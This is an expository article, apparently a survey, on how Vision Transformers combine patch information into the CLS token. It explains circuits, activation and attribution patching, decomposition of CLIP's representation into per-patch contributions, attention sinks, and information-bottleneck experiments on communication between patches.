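# How Vision Transformers combine patches into an image representation: circuits and causal tests of the CLS token

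## Patches, the CLS token and what counts as a circuit

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares, much as a language model processes a sentence as a sequence of words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, changing the transformer architecture from language processing as little as they could. After training on very large image collections, their models matched or beat the convolutional networks that had dominated computer vision until then.

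A ViT receives an image as a couple of hundred patches and has to combine the evidence in them into one answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations of a trained network, which here means finding where and how it combines that evidence.

### One image through ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of the Vision Transformer, with patches 16 pixels wide. It divides a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches, in 14 rows of 14. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a 768-dimensional vector called the patch token. (The two 768s match by coincidence; larger models use wider vectors.) The model then adds the CLS token, short for "classification", to the front of the sequence. This vector is learned in training and has no image content, so it starts out the same for every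 image. The model also adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 vectors, because a patch's position in the image can't be determined from its pixels alone.

The 197 tokens pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention block with 12 parallel heads, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a network that expands each token's vector from 768 to 3,072 dimensions and compresses it back to 768. After the last layer, a classifier turns the final CLS vector into one score, or logit, per class. The classifier does not use the final vectors of the 196 patch tokens.

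What happens inside a layer fits in two lines. Write $x_i$ for the current vector of token $i$, with $i=0$ for CLS:

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{12}\sum_{j=0}^{196} A^h_{ij}\,W^h_O W^h_V\,\mathrm{LN}(x_j)$$

$$x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x_i'))$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. The attention weight $A^h_{ij}$ sets how strongly token $i$ attends to token $j$ in head $h$. The head computes this weight by comparing a query vector made from token $i$ with a key vector made from token $j$. For each token $i$, the weights over all 197 tokens sum to one. The matrices $W^h_V$ and $W^h_O$ determine what the head copies from token $j$ and in which direction it writes the copy into token $i$.

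Both lines only add to $x_i$, so a token's vector at any depth is its starting embedding plus everything that heads and MLPs have added to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They also showed that the usual formula for attention, which joins the heads' results before one large multiplication, is equivalent to the sum over independent heads written above.

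Other tokens appear only in the first line. The MLP works on each token separately, so it can transform what a token already holds but cannot bring in information from other tokens. Everything image-specific in the CLS token therefore came through an attention head. Information about a dog's ear may have come directly from the ear's patch token, or from another token that attended to it in an earlier layer, since any token in a ViT, CLS or patch, can attend to any other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads attend across most of the image even in the lowest layers. A patch token deep in the network may no longer represent its own patch, and some patch tokens come to hold information about the whole image.

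The last layer's attention block is the final point where patch tokens can affect CLS. The MLP that follows also changes the patch tokens, but those changes cannot affect the prediction if the classifier uses only CLS.

### What the CLS token has to represent

The CLS token is a convention inherited from language models, and a ViT can work without it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried classifying the average of the final patch tokens. This did very badly at first because of the learning rate; with a suitable one, both designs performed about equally well. A model that uses the average has no CLS token attending to the patches, so findings about CLS don't automatically apply to it.

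In models with a CLS token, how early it begins to matter is open to dispute. It is often described as accumulating global information layer by layer, but Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, concluded that it gathers this information mostly in the last layer. They left CLS out of the first 11 layers of a ViT-B/16 and inserted the same vector for every image at the twelfth. The altered network still classified 78.61% of ImageNet validation images correctly, against 84.20% for the intact one. This shows that patch tokens can gather most of the information needed for classification without CLS in the first 11 layers. It is weaker evidence about the intact model, which may well use CLS earlier.

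Training also affects what CLS contains. A supervised classifier needs a CLS vector that separates a fixed list of classes, typically the 1,000 in ImageNet, and its training doesn't directly reward keeping anything else. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that matching images and captions get similar vectors. A class score is then the dot product between the image's vector and the vector of a text naming the class, so the image vector has to hold whatever captions tend to mention. Ghiasi and colleagues found neurons in CLIP-trained ViTs that respond to abstract themes such as music or morbidity, while vision-only models had features for physical objects and shapes. DINO uses no labels or captions to define what CLS should represent. It learns by self-distillation, in which the network matches the outputs of another copy of itself. It is unsettled how much these differences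 change the internal mechanism, so it matters which kind of model a study used.

### Nodes, edges and circuits

The idea of a circuit comes from research on vision models. Around 2020, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill* traced how simple features combine into complex ones in a convolutional network, where each unit sees only a small neighbourhood of the layer below. Elhage and colleagues extended this approach to transformer language models, and most of the methods were developed there. Work on ViTs came later. Sonia Joseph's open-source library Prisma adapted the language-model tools for vision, and by the time its paper appeared (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, *Prisma*, 2025), it covered more than 75 image and video models and included over 80 pre-trained sparse autoencoders (networks that split an activation into a few features). In October 2026, *Metonymic Circuits for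 Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* described the mechanistic study of ViTs as "still emerging".

To speak of a circuit one first has to draw the model as a graph. A node is a component, usually one attention head or one MLP. An edge from node $u$ to node $v$ stands for what $u$ writes into the residual stream and $v$ later takes as input. Because the stream is a sum, $u$ and $v$ can be many layers apart. A circuit, in the definition that Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use for ViTs, is a subset $E_C$ of all edges $E$. It is faithful for a task if

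$$M(E) - M(E_C) \le \epsilon,$$

where $M$ measures performance on the task, for instance accuracy, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. To compute $M(E_C)$, they leave the circuit's edges intact and feed all other edges activations from an image that lacks the evidence in question.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to find such a subset. A researcher picks a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, decides how finely to divide the model, and then removes edges that hardly change the metric when corrupted. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the removal. On a task where the language model GPT-2 Small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

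In a ViT, the choice of granularity strongly affects both the size of the graph and what it can show. ViT-B/16 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so the graph has 156 nodes if each node covers all tokens at once. Such a graph can show that a head matters but not which patches it matters for. Giving every token its own copy of each node makes it possible to find those patches, but increases the graph to 30,732 nodes. Even a faithful circuit may not be the smallest one, and knowing which edges suffice does not explain what they compute.

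### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who reports that the patch token on a dog's ear "matters" for the answer "Border collie" may have shown any of three things.

Saying that the CLS token contains some information can mean that the information is decodable from it. The standard test is linear probing, which trains a linear classifier on the token's activations over many labelled images and measures its accuracy on images it has not seen. High accuracy means the information is present in an accessible form, but not that any later layer uses it.

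Another claim is that the token contributes to the output. Since the CLS residual stream is a sum, we can isolate the term $A^h_{0j}W^h_OW^h_V\mathrm{LN}(x_j)$, which is what patch $j$ writes into CLS through head $h$, and measure how far it pushes the output towards a class. This is the patch's direct contribution. It describes a single run of the model, leaves out any effect the patch has through later layers, and doesn't show whether something else would have compensated if the term were missing.

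The strongest claim is that changing the token changes the output, and only an intervention can establish that. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a ViT trained to count objects. By the middle layers, a probe could recover the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the CLS token at that depth did not change the model's answer.

### Ablation and patching

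Ablation, the simplest intervention, replaces an activation with zeros or its average over a dataset to test what the model does worse without it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning inside a network. Ablation also removes all the information in the activation, relevant or not, and tends to push the model into states it would never reach on its own.

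Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement comes from another real input. Run the model on a source image $s$ and store its activations. Then run it on a target image $t$, but at layer $\ell$ overwrite token $i$:

$$h^{\ell}_{t,i} \leftarrow h^{\ell}_{s,i}$$

Activation patching replaces an activation in the target run, recomputes the remaining layers, and compares the output with that of the unpatched run. If $a$ is the target's own activation, $a+\delta$ the replacement and $M$ the chosen metric, the effect is $\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a)$. A common metric is the logit difference, the score of the correct class minus that of a rival. It registers partial effects that accuracy would miss, but a replacement that only damages the model can also raise it by lowering the rival's score.

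Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* reports that, in an image containing a cat and a dog, patching the CLS position of a single late attention head (layer 11, head 4, in a numbering that appears to start at 0) switched the prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. The paper leaves open whether that head plays the same role in other images.

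Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates, and the same reasoning applies to images. Suppose a class score rises only when the model has detected both an ear and a muzzle. Corrupting either one in a clean run lowers the score, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does nothing, so a test of sufficiency misses both. If either feature is enough on its own, restoring one raises the score but corrupting one does nothing, so a test of necessity misses both. Such redundancy exists in language models, where backup heads partly take over when a researcher disables the main one.

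A related worry is that circuits are built from effects measured one component at a time, on the assumption that each effect stays the same when other components change. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) prove that in idealised cases patching single sites cannot detect certain interactions between them. However, when they directly tested one well-known connection in GPT-2 Small, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Their experiments don't show how often missing such interactions misleads researchers studying ViTs.

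Activation patching is also slow, since every component needs its own forward pass. For the 30,732 token-level nodes above, that means 30,732 passes per image pair. Attribution patching replaces them with a first-order estimate,

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta,$$

the gradient of the metric times the change in the activation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, obtained scores for every edge of a model from two forward passes and one backward pass. Averaged over three language tasks, their ranking recovered known circuits better than ACDC did. The individual scores were another matter: on one of the tasks they correlated only weakly with true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$).

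*AtP* (2024) describes two ways in which attribution patching's estimate misses important components. The gradient is a poor guide where attention has saturated, and positive and negative effects can cancel. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinearities downstream of the patched component and correct for it with one additional backward pass. All three studies used language models. For a ViT, it seems sensible to use attribution patching to shortlist components and then test those components with real patching.

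### Why images are harder than sentences

A much-studied test prompt for language models has only fifteen words. John and Mary visit a shop, Mary hands over some milk, and the model must name the person who gets it. By contrast, ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens for every image, and its 144 heads produce about 5.6 million attention weights. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) identifies this as one obstacle to finding circuits at scale, especially for interactions between tokens.

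Patches also have no vocabulary. Researchers can match a language model's internal state to a word, but in Joseph's example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The 1,000 ImageNet classes are a rough substitute. When Joseph applied the classifier to individual patch tokens, it correctly labelled patches on a cat as cat, but labelled the middle of a green apple as a bagel. Many internal features of vision models have no concise description and are easier to understand from the images that activate them most.

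Circuit research on language models has settled on a handful of sharply defined tasks, such as identifying who receives an object in a sentence. Vision has few equivalents, so researchers often study recognition of a given class, which probably involves several behaviours.

The last difficulty is how to corrupt the input. Changing "The Colosseum is in" to "The Louvre is in" alters one fact and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. It is harder to change a single fact in an image. A zebra covers many patches, and removing it removes its stripes, outline and legs together. Żukowska and colleagues cut out the object and have an inpainting model fill the hole with plausible background. The scene still looks natural, but this removes all the evidence for the class at once and adds new pixels whose effect is hard to rule out. Huang and Chang avoided the problem by drawing their own images, black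 shapes aligned exactly with the patch grid, so that they could delete an object by emptying its patches. This corruption is very clean, but their model only handles images of squares and rectangles.

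## Measuring what each patch writes into the CLS token

We can compute every patch's direct contribution to a class score from one forward pass, without intervening on the model. Researchers have done this mostly on CLIP, where the text encoder supplies directions to measure against. It is harder to decide what we can infer from patch 57's contribution about the piece of the image at position 57.

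### Splitting the final CLS vector into terms

Write $x_j^{\ell}$ for token $j$ after layer $\ell$. Following the CLS token through all $L$ layers gives

$$x_0^{L} = x_0^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=0}^{N} c_j^{\ell h} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m^{\ell}, \qquad c_j^{\ell h} = A_{0j}^{\ell h}\,W_O^{\ell h}W_V^{\ell h}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_j^{\ell-1}).$$

Here $x_0^0$ is the starting CLS vector, $m^\ell$ is what the MLP in layer $\ell$ adds to CLS, and $c_j^{\ell h}$ is the direct contribution of token $j$ through head $h$ in layer $\ell$. ViT-B/16 has 28,368 attention terms and 12 MLP terms. (Heads also have bias vectors, but these add the same amount for every image because the attention weights sum to one.) Summing the attention terms over tokens gives each head's contribution, and summing them over heads and layers gives each token's contribution.

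To get from these vectors to a class score, we need the classifier's weight vector for the class, $w_c$. In CLIP, the text vector for the class name, carried back through the model's final projection matrix, does the same job. One obstacle is the final LayerNorm, which divides the CLS vector by its own standard deviation $\sigma$ and so ties every term to all the others. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, take the mean and $\sigma$ from the actual forward pass and treat them as fixed numbers. The LayerNorm then becomes a linear map:

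$$\text{logit}_c = \tilde w_c^{\top} x_0^{L} + \text{const}, \qquad \tilde w_c = \frac{\gamma \odot w_c}{\sigma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the LayerNorm's learned scale. The constant collects the mean, the learned shift and any classifier bias. Gandelsman and colleagues split the LayerNorm's part of it equally among the attention terms, which moves every patch's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. What patch $j$ adds to class $c$ through one head is then a product of two numbers:

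$$s_j = A_{0j}\, r_j, \qquad r_j = \tilde w_c^{\top} W_O W_V\,\mathrm{LN}(x_j).$$

The read-out $r_j$ is what the patch would add if CLS gave it all of that head's attention.

The scores add up exactly to the logit of the run that produced them. They do not predict what the logit would be without patch $j$, because removing a term would change $\sigma$ and, except in the last layer, the input to later attention blocks. A patch can also raise the scores of all classes equally, which does not change the prediction. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore subtract the average heatmap over all ImageNet class descriptions from each class's heatmap.

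### Attention weight and contribution

Suppose that in one head, CLS gives a patch of sky an attention weight of 0.6, and the sky's read-out for "zebra" is 0.2, so the sky contributes 0.12. A patch of striped flank gets a weight of only 0.1 but has a read-out of 3.0, so it contributes 0.30. A third patch gets the remaining 0.3 and has a read-out of −0.5, so it subtracts 0.15, and the head as a whole adds 0.27. An attention map of this head would highlight the sky and rank the third patch second, without showing that the third patch lowers the score for "zebra".

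The general argument comes from work on language models. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) used it to explain an earlier finding that BERT's separator token received very large attention weights, yet changing those weights did not affect the model's predictions. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, split a token's contribution into its attention weight, the relative length of its transformed vector, and the cosine between that vector and the output. They ranked tokens by several measures and removed the top or bottom of each ranking in four language models. Raw attention was the worst at identifying important tokens, and their full measure was the best. However, their measure compares tokens with the attention layer's own output, so a patch could score highly without moving CLS towards any particular class. For questions about classification, the read-out along $\tilde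 w_c$ therefore seems the better choice.

The same problem is acute in ViTs. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied sinks, which are tokens that attract disproportionate attention from many others. They found two kinds in the giant version of DINOv2, a self-supervised ViT. Some sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length, so attending to them added almost nothing. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and wrote nearly the same vector into every token that attended to them. Both kinds look alike in attention maps. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in one group of vision-language models, sinks took 29–77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3–16% of the output's length.

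A sink can matter even if its contribution is near zero. When Fesser and colleagues set the sinks' short value vectors to zero, the final patch representations hardly changed, but blocking attention to the same sinks was disruptive. Attention weights must sum to one, so blocking a sink shifts its attention to other tokens, whose values are not small. The decomposition cannot show this effect because it takes the attention weights as given.

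### Which layers and heads write CLIP's answer

Gandelsman and colleagues applied the decomposition to three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They replaced groups of terms in the final sum with their averages over the ImageNet validation set (mean-ablation) and measured zero-shot accuracy, which is accuracy without any training on the task. Mean-ablating the direct contributions of every MLP lowered the ViT-L/14 model's accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12%. Mean-ablating what CLS wrote into itself through attention lowered it about as much. Among the attention layers, only the last four had a large direct effect. So in these models, the image-specific part of the CLS vector that determines the class comes almost entirely from what CLS reads from patches in the last four layers.

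They then tried to label the 64 heads in those layers of ViT-L/14 with an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with a head's outputs over many images and a pool of 3,498 image descriptions, most of them written by ChatGPT. It picks the description whose text vector accounts for the most variation in the head's output, removes that direction from both the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. Some heads got very uniform lists. The top descriptions for layer 22, head 1 (counting from 0) were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere. Other heads seemed to specialise in colours, counting or places. When they kept only 60 text directions per head and averaged everything else, accuracy was still 72.77%.

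Many heads had no clear theme, and even a coherent list of descriptions needs interpreting. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) notes that TextSpan returns descriptions without assigning a concept, and adds a score for how consistently a head's descriptions fit one. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) raises the more serious problem that a head labelled "water background" might represent either the water itself or the learned association between water and certain birds. When *Debiasing CLIP* looked for the components that classify the background rather than the bird, a different head contributed the most.

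A test on the Waterbirds dataset suggests that the labels do have practical value. The dataset's images show birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and models tend to misclassify a waterbird on land. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the output of each head they had labelled as representing locations with its average, ViT-L/14's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Ablating ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five trials, so the labels account for perhaps 15 of the 25 points. In the largest model, ablating the labelled heads raised accuracy by only about six points, and ablating random heads did not raise it.

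Summing the contributions over heads instead of tokens gives a heatmap of which image positions pushed the CLS token towards a given text. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn object outlines, these heatmaps scored a mean intersection over union (mIoU, the overlap between predicted and true regions) of 54.50%, against 43.83% for raw attention. This result fits the argument about read-outs, but the advantage may depend on the set-up. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) ran the same comparison with a ViT-B/16 in *LeGrad*. There the heatmaps scored only 40.26%, below raw attention, but they still beat it on the other two measures.

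### Models without a text encoder

Most ViTs have no text encoder that can be used to label directions in their representations, and some have no single CLS stream to expand into a sum of contributions. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) addresses the second problem by automating the decomposition. Its RepDecompose function traces the computational graph backwards from the model's output, splitting each linear operation into a sum and stopping at nonlinear operations. This also works for architectures that merge patches or restrict attention to windows.

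For the naming problem, they train one linear map per component so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image. Unconstrained maps could fit this target while inflating a feature that a component barely represents. They prove that maps which preserve the relative lengths of vectors, both within and between components, must be rotations or reflections with a common scaling factor, so they penalise departures from that form. They could check the result on DeiT, a supervised ViT, because its classifier gives each component a reference list of ten ImageNet classes. Their maps recovered 18.5% of these exactly, against 8% for a single shared map. This is a clear improvement, but most exact labels are still wrong, and I would trust the text labels in these models less than those in CLIP.

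The ablations show that not every model depends on its last few layers as heavily as CLIP does. In CLIP and DINOv2, replacing the direct contributions of the last few layers with their averages quickly reduced ImageNet accuracy to zero. In models trained on ImageNet, whether with labels (DeiT) or without (DINO), accuracy fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were ablated. The paper interprets this as redundancy, with several layers writing the same useful features. Many components also share a feature, so the paper ranks components by how strongly each tracks it instead of assigning every head one role.

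On Waterbirds, ablating the ten components most specific to location raised worst-group accuracy in all six models, for example from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO. But accuracy fell for birds in their usual surroundings. In CLIP, accuracy for waterbirds on water dropped from 92.0% to 81.4%, as one would expect if the model had been using the background as evidence.

### Contributions as local features

CLIP's final patch tokens work poorly for classifying the image regions they cover. In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether what each patch writes into the CLS token works better. They take each patch's contribution to CLS in one layer, summed over heads, project it into CLIP's joint image-text space, and compare it with the embeddings of class names. Their formula leaves out the final LayerNorm, so the resulting features are not exact shares of CLIP's image vector.

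The features were tested on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with boxes drawn around objects. Region accuracy is how often the average feature inside a box matches the right category. Pointing accuracy is how often the patch that best matches the category lies inside the box.

| Feature | Region, B/16 | Pointing, B/16 | Region, L/14 | Pointing, L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch token | 11.3% | 19.9% | 8.7% | 14.0% |
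| Value vector, last layer | 8.4% | 21.8% | 7.4% | 26.4% |
| Contribution, fourth layer from the end | 7.9% | 38.4% | 35.8% | 60.8% |
| Contribution, last layer | 43.1% | 65.7% | 47.1% | 68.9% |

Much of the information that the final patch tokens seem to lack is present in the last attention block. In ViT-B/16, that block's output at the patch positions reached a region accuracy of 35.7%, but adding it to the patches' residual stream lowered the accuracy to 15.1%. Replacing the last MLP's output with its average over positions made little difference, so the MLP is probably not the main cause of the low accuracy. A patch's residual stream apparently contains a lot that CLIP's text directions don't capture, and this obscures the part they do.

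The value vectors are the patches' transformed content before CLS applies its attention weights, and the comparison with them is less clear than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues also labelled every patch directly on five segmentation benchmarks. Last-layer contributions averaged 25.6% mIoU, far above the 11.9% of final patch tokens but slightly below the 26.3% of the plain value vectors. This may be because, within one head, the attention weight changes only the length of a patch's vector. It can therefore affect which patches dominate the average over a box, but not which class each patch resembles most. With several heads, the weights also change how much each head contributes to a patch's vector, but that seems not to have helped on these benchmarks.

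The full TraceCLIP method uses the contributions only as a guide, to give each patch a provisional class and a confidence. It then treats the patch grid as a network in which crossing a confident class boundary greatly lengthens a path, computes the shortest path between every pair of patches, and weakens the exchange of information between patches that are far apart by this measure. Finally, it pools the patches' last-layer value vectors according to visual similarity, adjusted by these distances. With ViT-B/16, TraceCLIP averaged 39.8% on the five benchmarks without a background class, compared with 38.2% for NACLIP, the best earlier method that needs no training. On three benchmarks with a background class, TraceCLIP averaged 42.7% and NACLIP 41.4%. With ViT-L/14, TraceCLIP beat the best earlier results by 4.5 and 2.9 points on the two groups of benchmarks. Pooling by visual similarity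 alone gave 37.5% on the first five benchmarks with ViT-B/16, so the contributions account for about two points of the final score.

### From a position to the image content there

The index $j$ in $c_j^{\ell h}$ refers to a token entering layer $\ell$. Balasubramanian and colleagues specify that this token is in the component's input and "not the input image". In ViT-B/16, a patch token has been through 11 attention blocks by the time CLS reads it in the last layer. Suppose the token for a grass patch next to a dog picks up information about the dog from the dog's patches in layer 8, and CLS reads the grass token in layer 12. The decomposition will correctly attribute the layer 12 contribution to the grass token, but it won't show that the information came from the dog's patches.

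How much this matters depends on how local the tokens still are. In a language model, *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimated that after the first layer a token's own input made up a median of 30.6% of its vector, though it was generally still the largest single source. For ViTs, Ghiasi and colleagues found that a single patch token taken after the last layer was enough to classify 75.75% of ImageNet images correctly on average, so by then nearly every patch token represents the whole image. But they also found that patches keep their spatial information until that layer, and CLS reads the patch tokens as they enter it, before the last round of mixing. The pointing results from TraceCLIP likewise suggest that late contributions often come from positions on the object. Neither finding rules out that a token on the dog's ear contributes "dog" only because it has read the muzzle,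 or that CLS also reads background tokens that hold global information.

The difficulty remains even when the architecture makes every patch's contribution explicit. In *SAP-ViT*, Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026) built a medical image classifier that ignores the final CLS token and takes a weighted sum of the final patch tokens, so that each logit splits exactly into one term per patch. They still warn that an influential patch token may not mark the image region responsible for the prediction, and they train a second network to estimate which input patches supplied the token's context. They describe this mapping as approximate, and it warrants caution because it starts from the patch tokens with the largest weights, regardless of their read-out for the predicted class. Part of its training objective also rewards the estimated context for resembling the token's own input patch, which may bias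 the map towards that patch's position.

Covering parts of the image is a more direct check. Bousselham and colleagues blacked out regions in the order given by Gandelsman's token maps and measured how ImageNet accuracy fell. The maps did about as well as Bousselham's gradient-based method when the highest-scoring regions were covered first, and slightly worse when the lowest-scoring regions were covered first. So on average the maps contain some information about which pixels the model needs. This average doesn't show whether the model needs a particular patch in a particular image, which has to be tested by intervening on that patch.

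### Effects that pass through later layers

A component's effect is direct if what it writes into CLS stays in the residual stream until the output, and indirect if it passes through another head or MLP on the way. The mean-ablations by Gandelsman and colleagues edit the final sum without rerunning any layers, so they measure only direct effects. Their finding that MLPs matter little is therefore limited to direct effects. For example, an MLP in layer 8 could detect the stripes that every zebra classification depends on and write the result into patch tokens that CLS reads in layer 11, but the decomposition would not count this contribution.

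The same three researchers followed this route in a second paper. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, define a neuron's second-order effect as everything it writes into any token that CLS then picks up through later attention heads:

$$\phi_n = \sum_{\ell'>\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i\,A_{0i}^{\ell' h}\; P\,W_O^{\ell' h}W_V^{\ell' h}\,w_n .$$

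Here $p_i$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on token $i$, $w_n$ is the direction it writes in, and $P$ projects into CLIP's joint space. In a 12-layer CLIP model, these effects were largest for MLPs in layers 8 to 10, just before or among the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron mattered for fewer than 2% of images. The formula still holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing where CLS attends. It also leaves out effects that pass through a later MLP.

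Averaging out the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 left ImageNet accuracy at 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages and letting the rest of the network respond left it at 52.3%. The researchers attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads in the language model Pythia-1B and found that ablating a late head often changed the output by less than its direct effect would suggest, though the repair was incomplete. A contribution score can therefore overstate how much the output would change if the term were removed.

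The sign of a score also needs careful interpretation. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) combines CLS attention with gradients to map patches for and against a class. It notes that its negative values describe the effect of tiny changes, not of removing the patch.

These problems affect terms from the last attention block least, because only the last MLP and the final LayerNorm come between them and the output. A large positive score for one of these terms is fairly good evidence that the information CLS received from that position pushed it towards the class. It is much weaker evidence about the pixels there, because most of the exchange between patches has already happened by that block.

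## What attention passes between patches

One way to learn what the exchange of information between patches achieves is to penalize it during training and see which exchanges the model still makes. Another is to look for attention heads with an identifiable function in ordinary models.

### Putting a price on communication

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, took the first approach with ViT-Tiny, a small ViT with 12 layers of three heads each. Since only attention moves information between patches, Murphy placed a noisy channel after each of the 36 heads. Let $\Delta_i^h$ be what head $h$ is about to write into patch $i$. An encoder network turns it into the means $\mu_k$ and variances $\sigma_k^2$ of a Gaussian distribution, the model draws a random vector $z_i^h$ from that distribution, and a decoder network turns $z_i^h$ back into an update for the patch's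 residual stream. The cost of the message is its KL divergence from a standard Gaussian:

$$D_i^h = \tfrac12\sum_k\left(\mu_k^2+\sigma_k^2-1-\ln\sigma_k^2\right).$$

If the encoder gives mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the input, $z$ is pure noise, which costs nothing and carries nothing. Moving the mean of one dimension by one standard deviation costs 0.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Averaged over patches, the KL divergence is an upper bound on how much information $z$ carries about the head's original output. Training then minimises

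$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{cls}} + \beta\sum_{h,i} D_i^h,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\beta$ sets the price of information. The price applies to everything a head writes into a patch, including whatever the patch has read from itself, so the total may overstate the communication between patches.

These models apply a linear classifier to the average of the final patch tokens instead of reading out from a CLS token, so each patch adds its own class scores to the result.

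A ViT-Tiny trained without any attention blocks classified 69.2% of validation images correctly on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 78.2% for the unmodified model. Both figures are averages over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Removing all communication between patches therefore lowered accuracy by nine points. The drop might be larger with 1,000 classes, where finer distinctions could depend on context.

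Accuracy rose fastest with the first information sent. Sending about one nat for every ten patches raised it by one to two points, and sending about one nat per patch added roughly two more. Over much of the range, accuracy grew in proportion to the logarithm of the information sent. With $\beta=0$, the models still fell about one point short of the unmodified ViT, so the channels themselves seem to reduce accuracy slightly.

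Communication between patches changed their votes more than it changed the final answers. Murphy measured disagreement by the effective number of classes among the patches' top choices, $1/\sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the share of patches whose top class is $c$. This number is 1 if all patches agree and 2 if they split evenly between two classes. Without attention, it often exceeded 50 for a single image, and the scores that patches contributed spanned 100 logits or more. Both the number and the span fell smoothly as $\beta$ decreased and patches could share more. For most images, though, the final class probabilities were similar across all the models, so averaging many conflicting votes often gave the same answer as averaging votes that nearly agreed.

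### A head that responds to repetition

At $\beta=10$, the strongest penalty Murphy analysed in detail, only one head was active, meaning it sent more than 0.01 nats to at least one patch in the validation set. Four heads were active at $\beta=4$, fourteen at $\beta=1$ and all 36 at $\beta=0.01$. The head active at $\beta=10$ was head 11.0, the first head in the last layer (counting from 0). It used one dimension of $z$, so its message was a single signed number, and it sent less than 0.5 nats to 99% of patches.

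Patches that received a strongly negative number tended to belong to repeated patterns, which suggested that the head marks patches with lookalikes elsewhere in the image. To test this, Murphy took a random patch from each of 1,024 images and pasted copies of it at 4, 16 or 64 other positions. Adding more copies moved the head's message further in the negative direction, even for very different starting patches. The attention maps also highlighted the copies' positions.

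Sixty-four copies overwrite about a third of the image, so part of the shift could come from the loss of other content. Pasting in unrelated patches instead would control for this. In the $\beta=4$ model, head 11.0 responded to the copies in the same way, but head 10.0 showed no systematic shift. This partly eases the concern, because it shows that copying doesn't disturb every head. It also shows that repetition can't explain all the early messages. The function of head 10.0 remains unclear.

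All three models trained at $\beta=10$ from different random seeds had an active head that appeared to respond to repetition. Murphy measured how much information about the patches the heads' messages shared, and the three heads matched closely. Head 11.0 at $\beta=4$ and head 6.0 at $\beta=1$ were weaker matches. Otherwise, the four heads at $\beta=4$ had few close counterparts among the 14 at $\beta=1$, so identifying the message that remains when communication is most restricted does little to explain a model without that restriction.

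The head's position in the last layer also limits what it can do. By then, each patch has gone through 11 layers with almost no information from the others, and only one MLP remains before the average. The head can adjust a patch's contribution to the average, perhaps by reducing it for grass that fills half the image, but it can't help combine an ear and a muzzle into a face.

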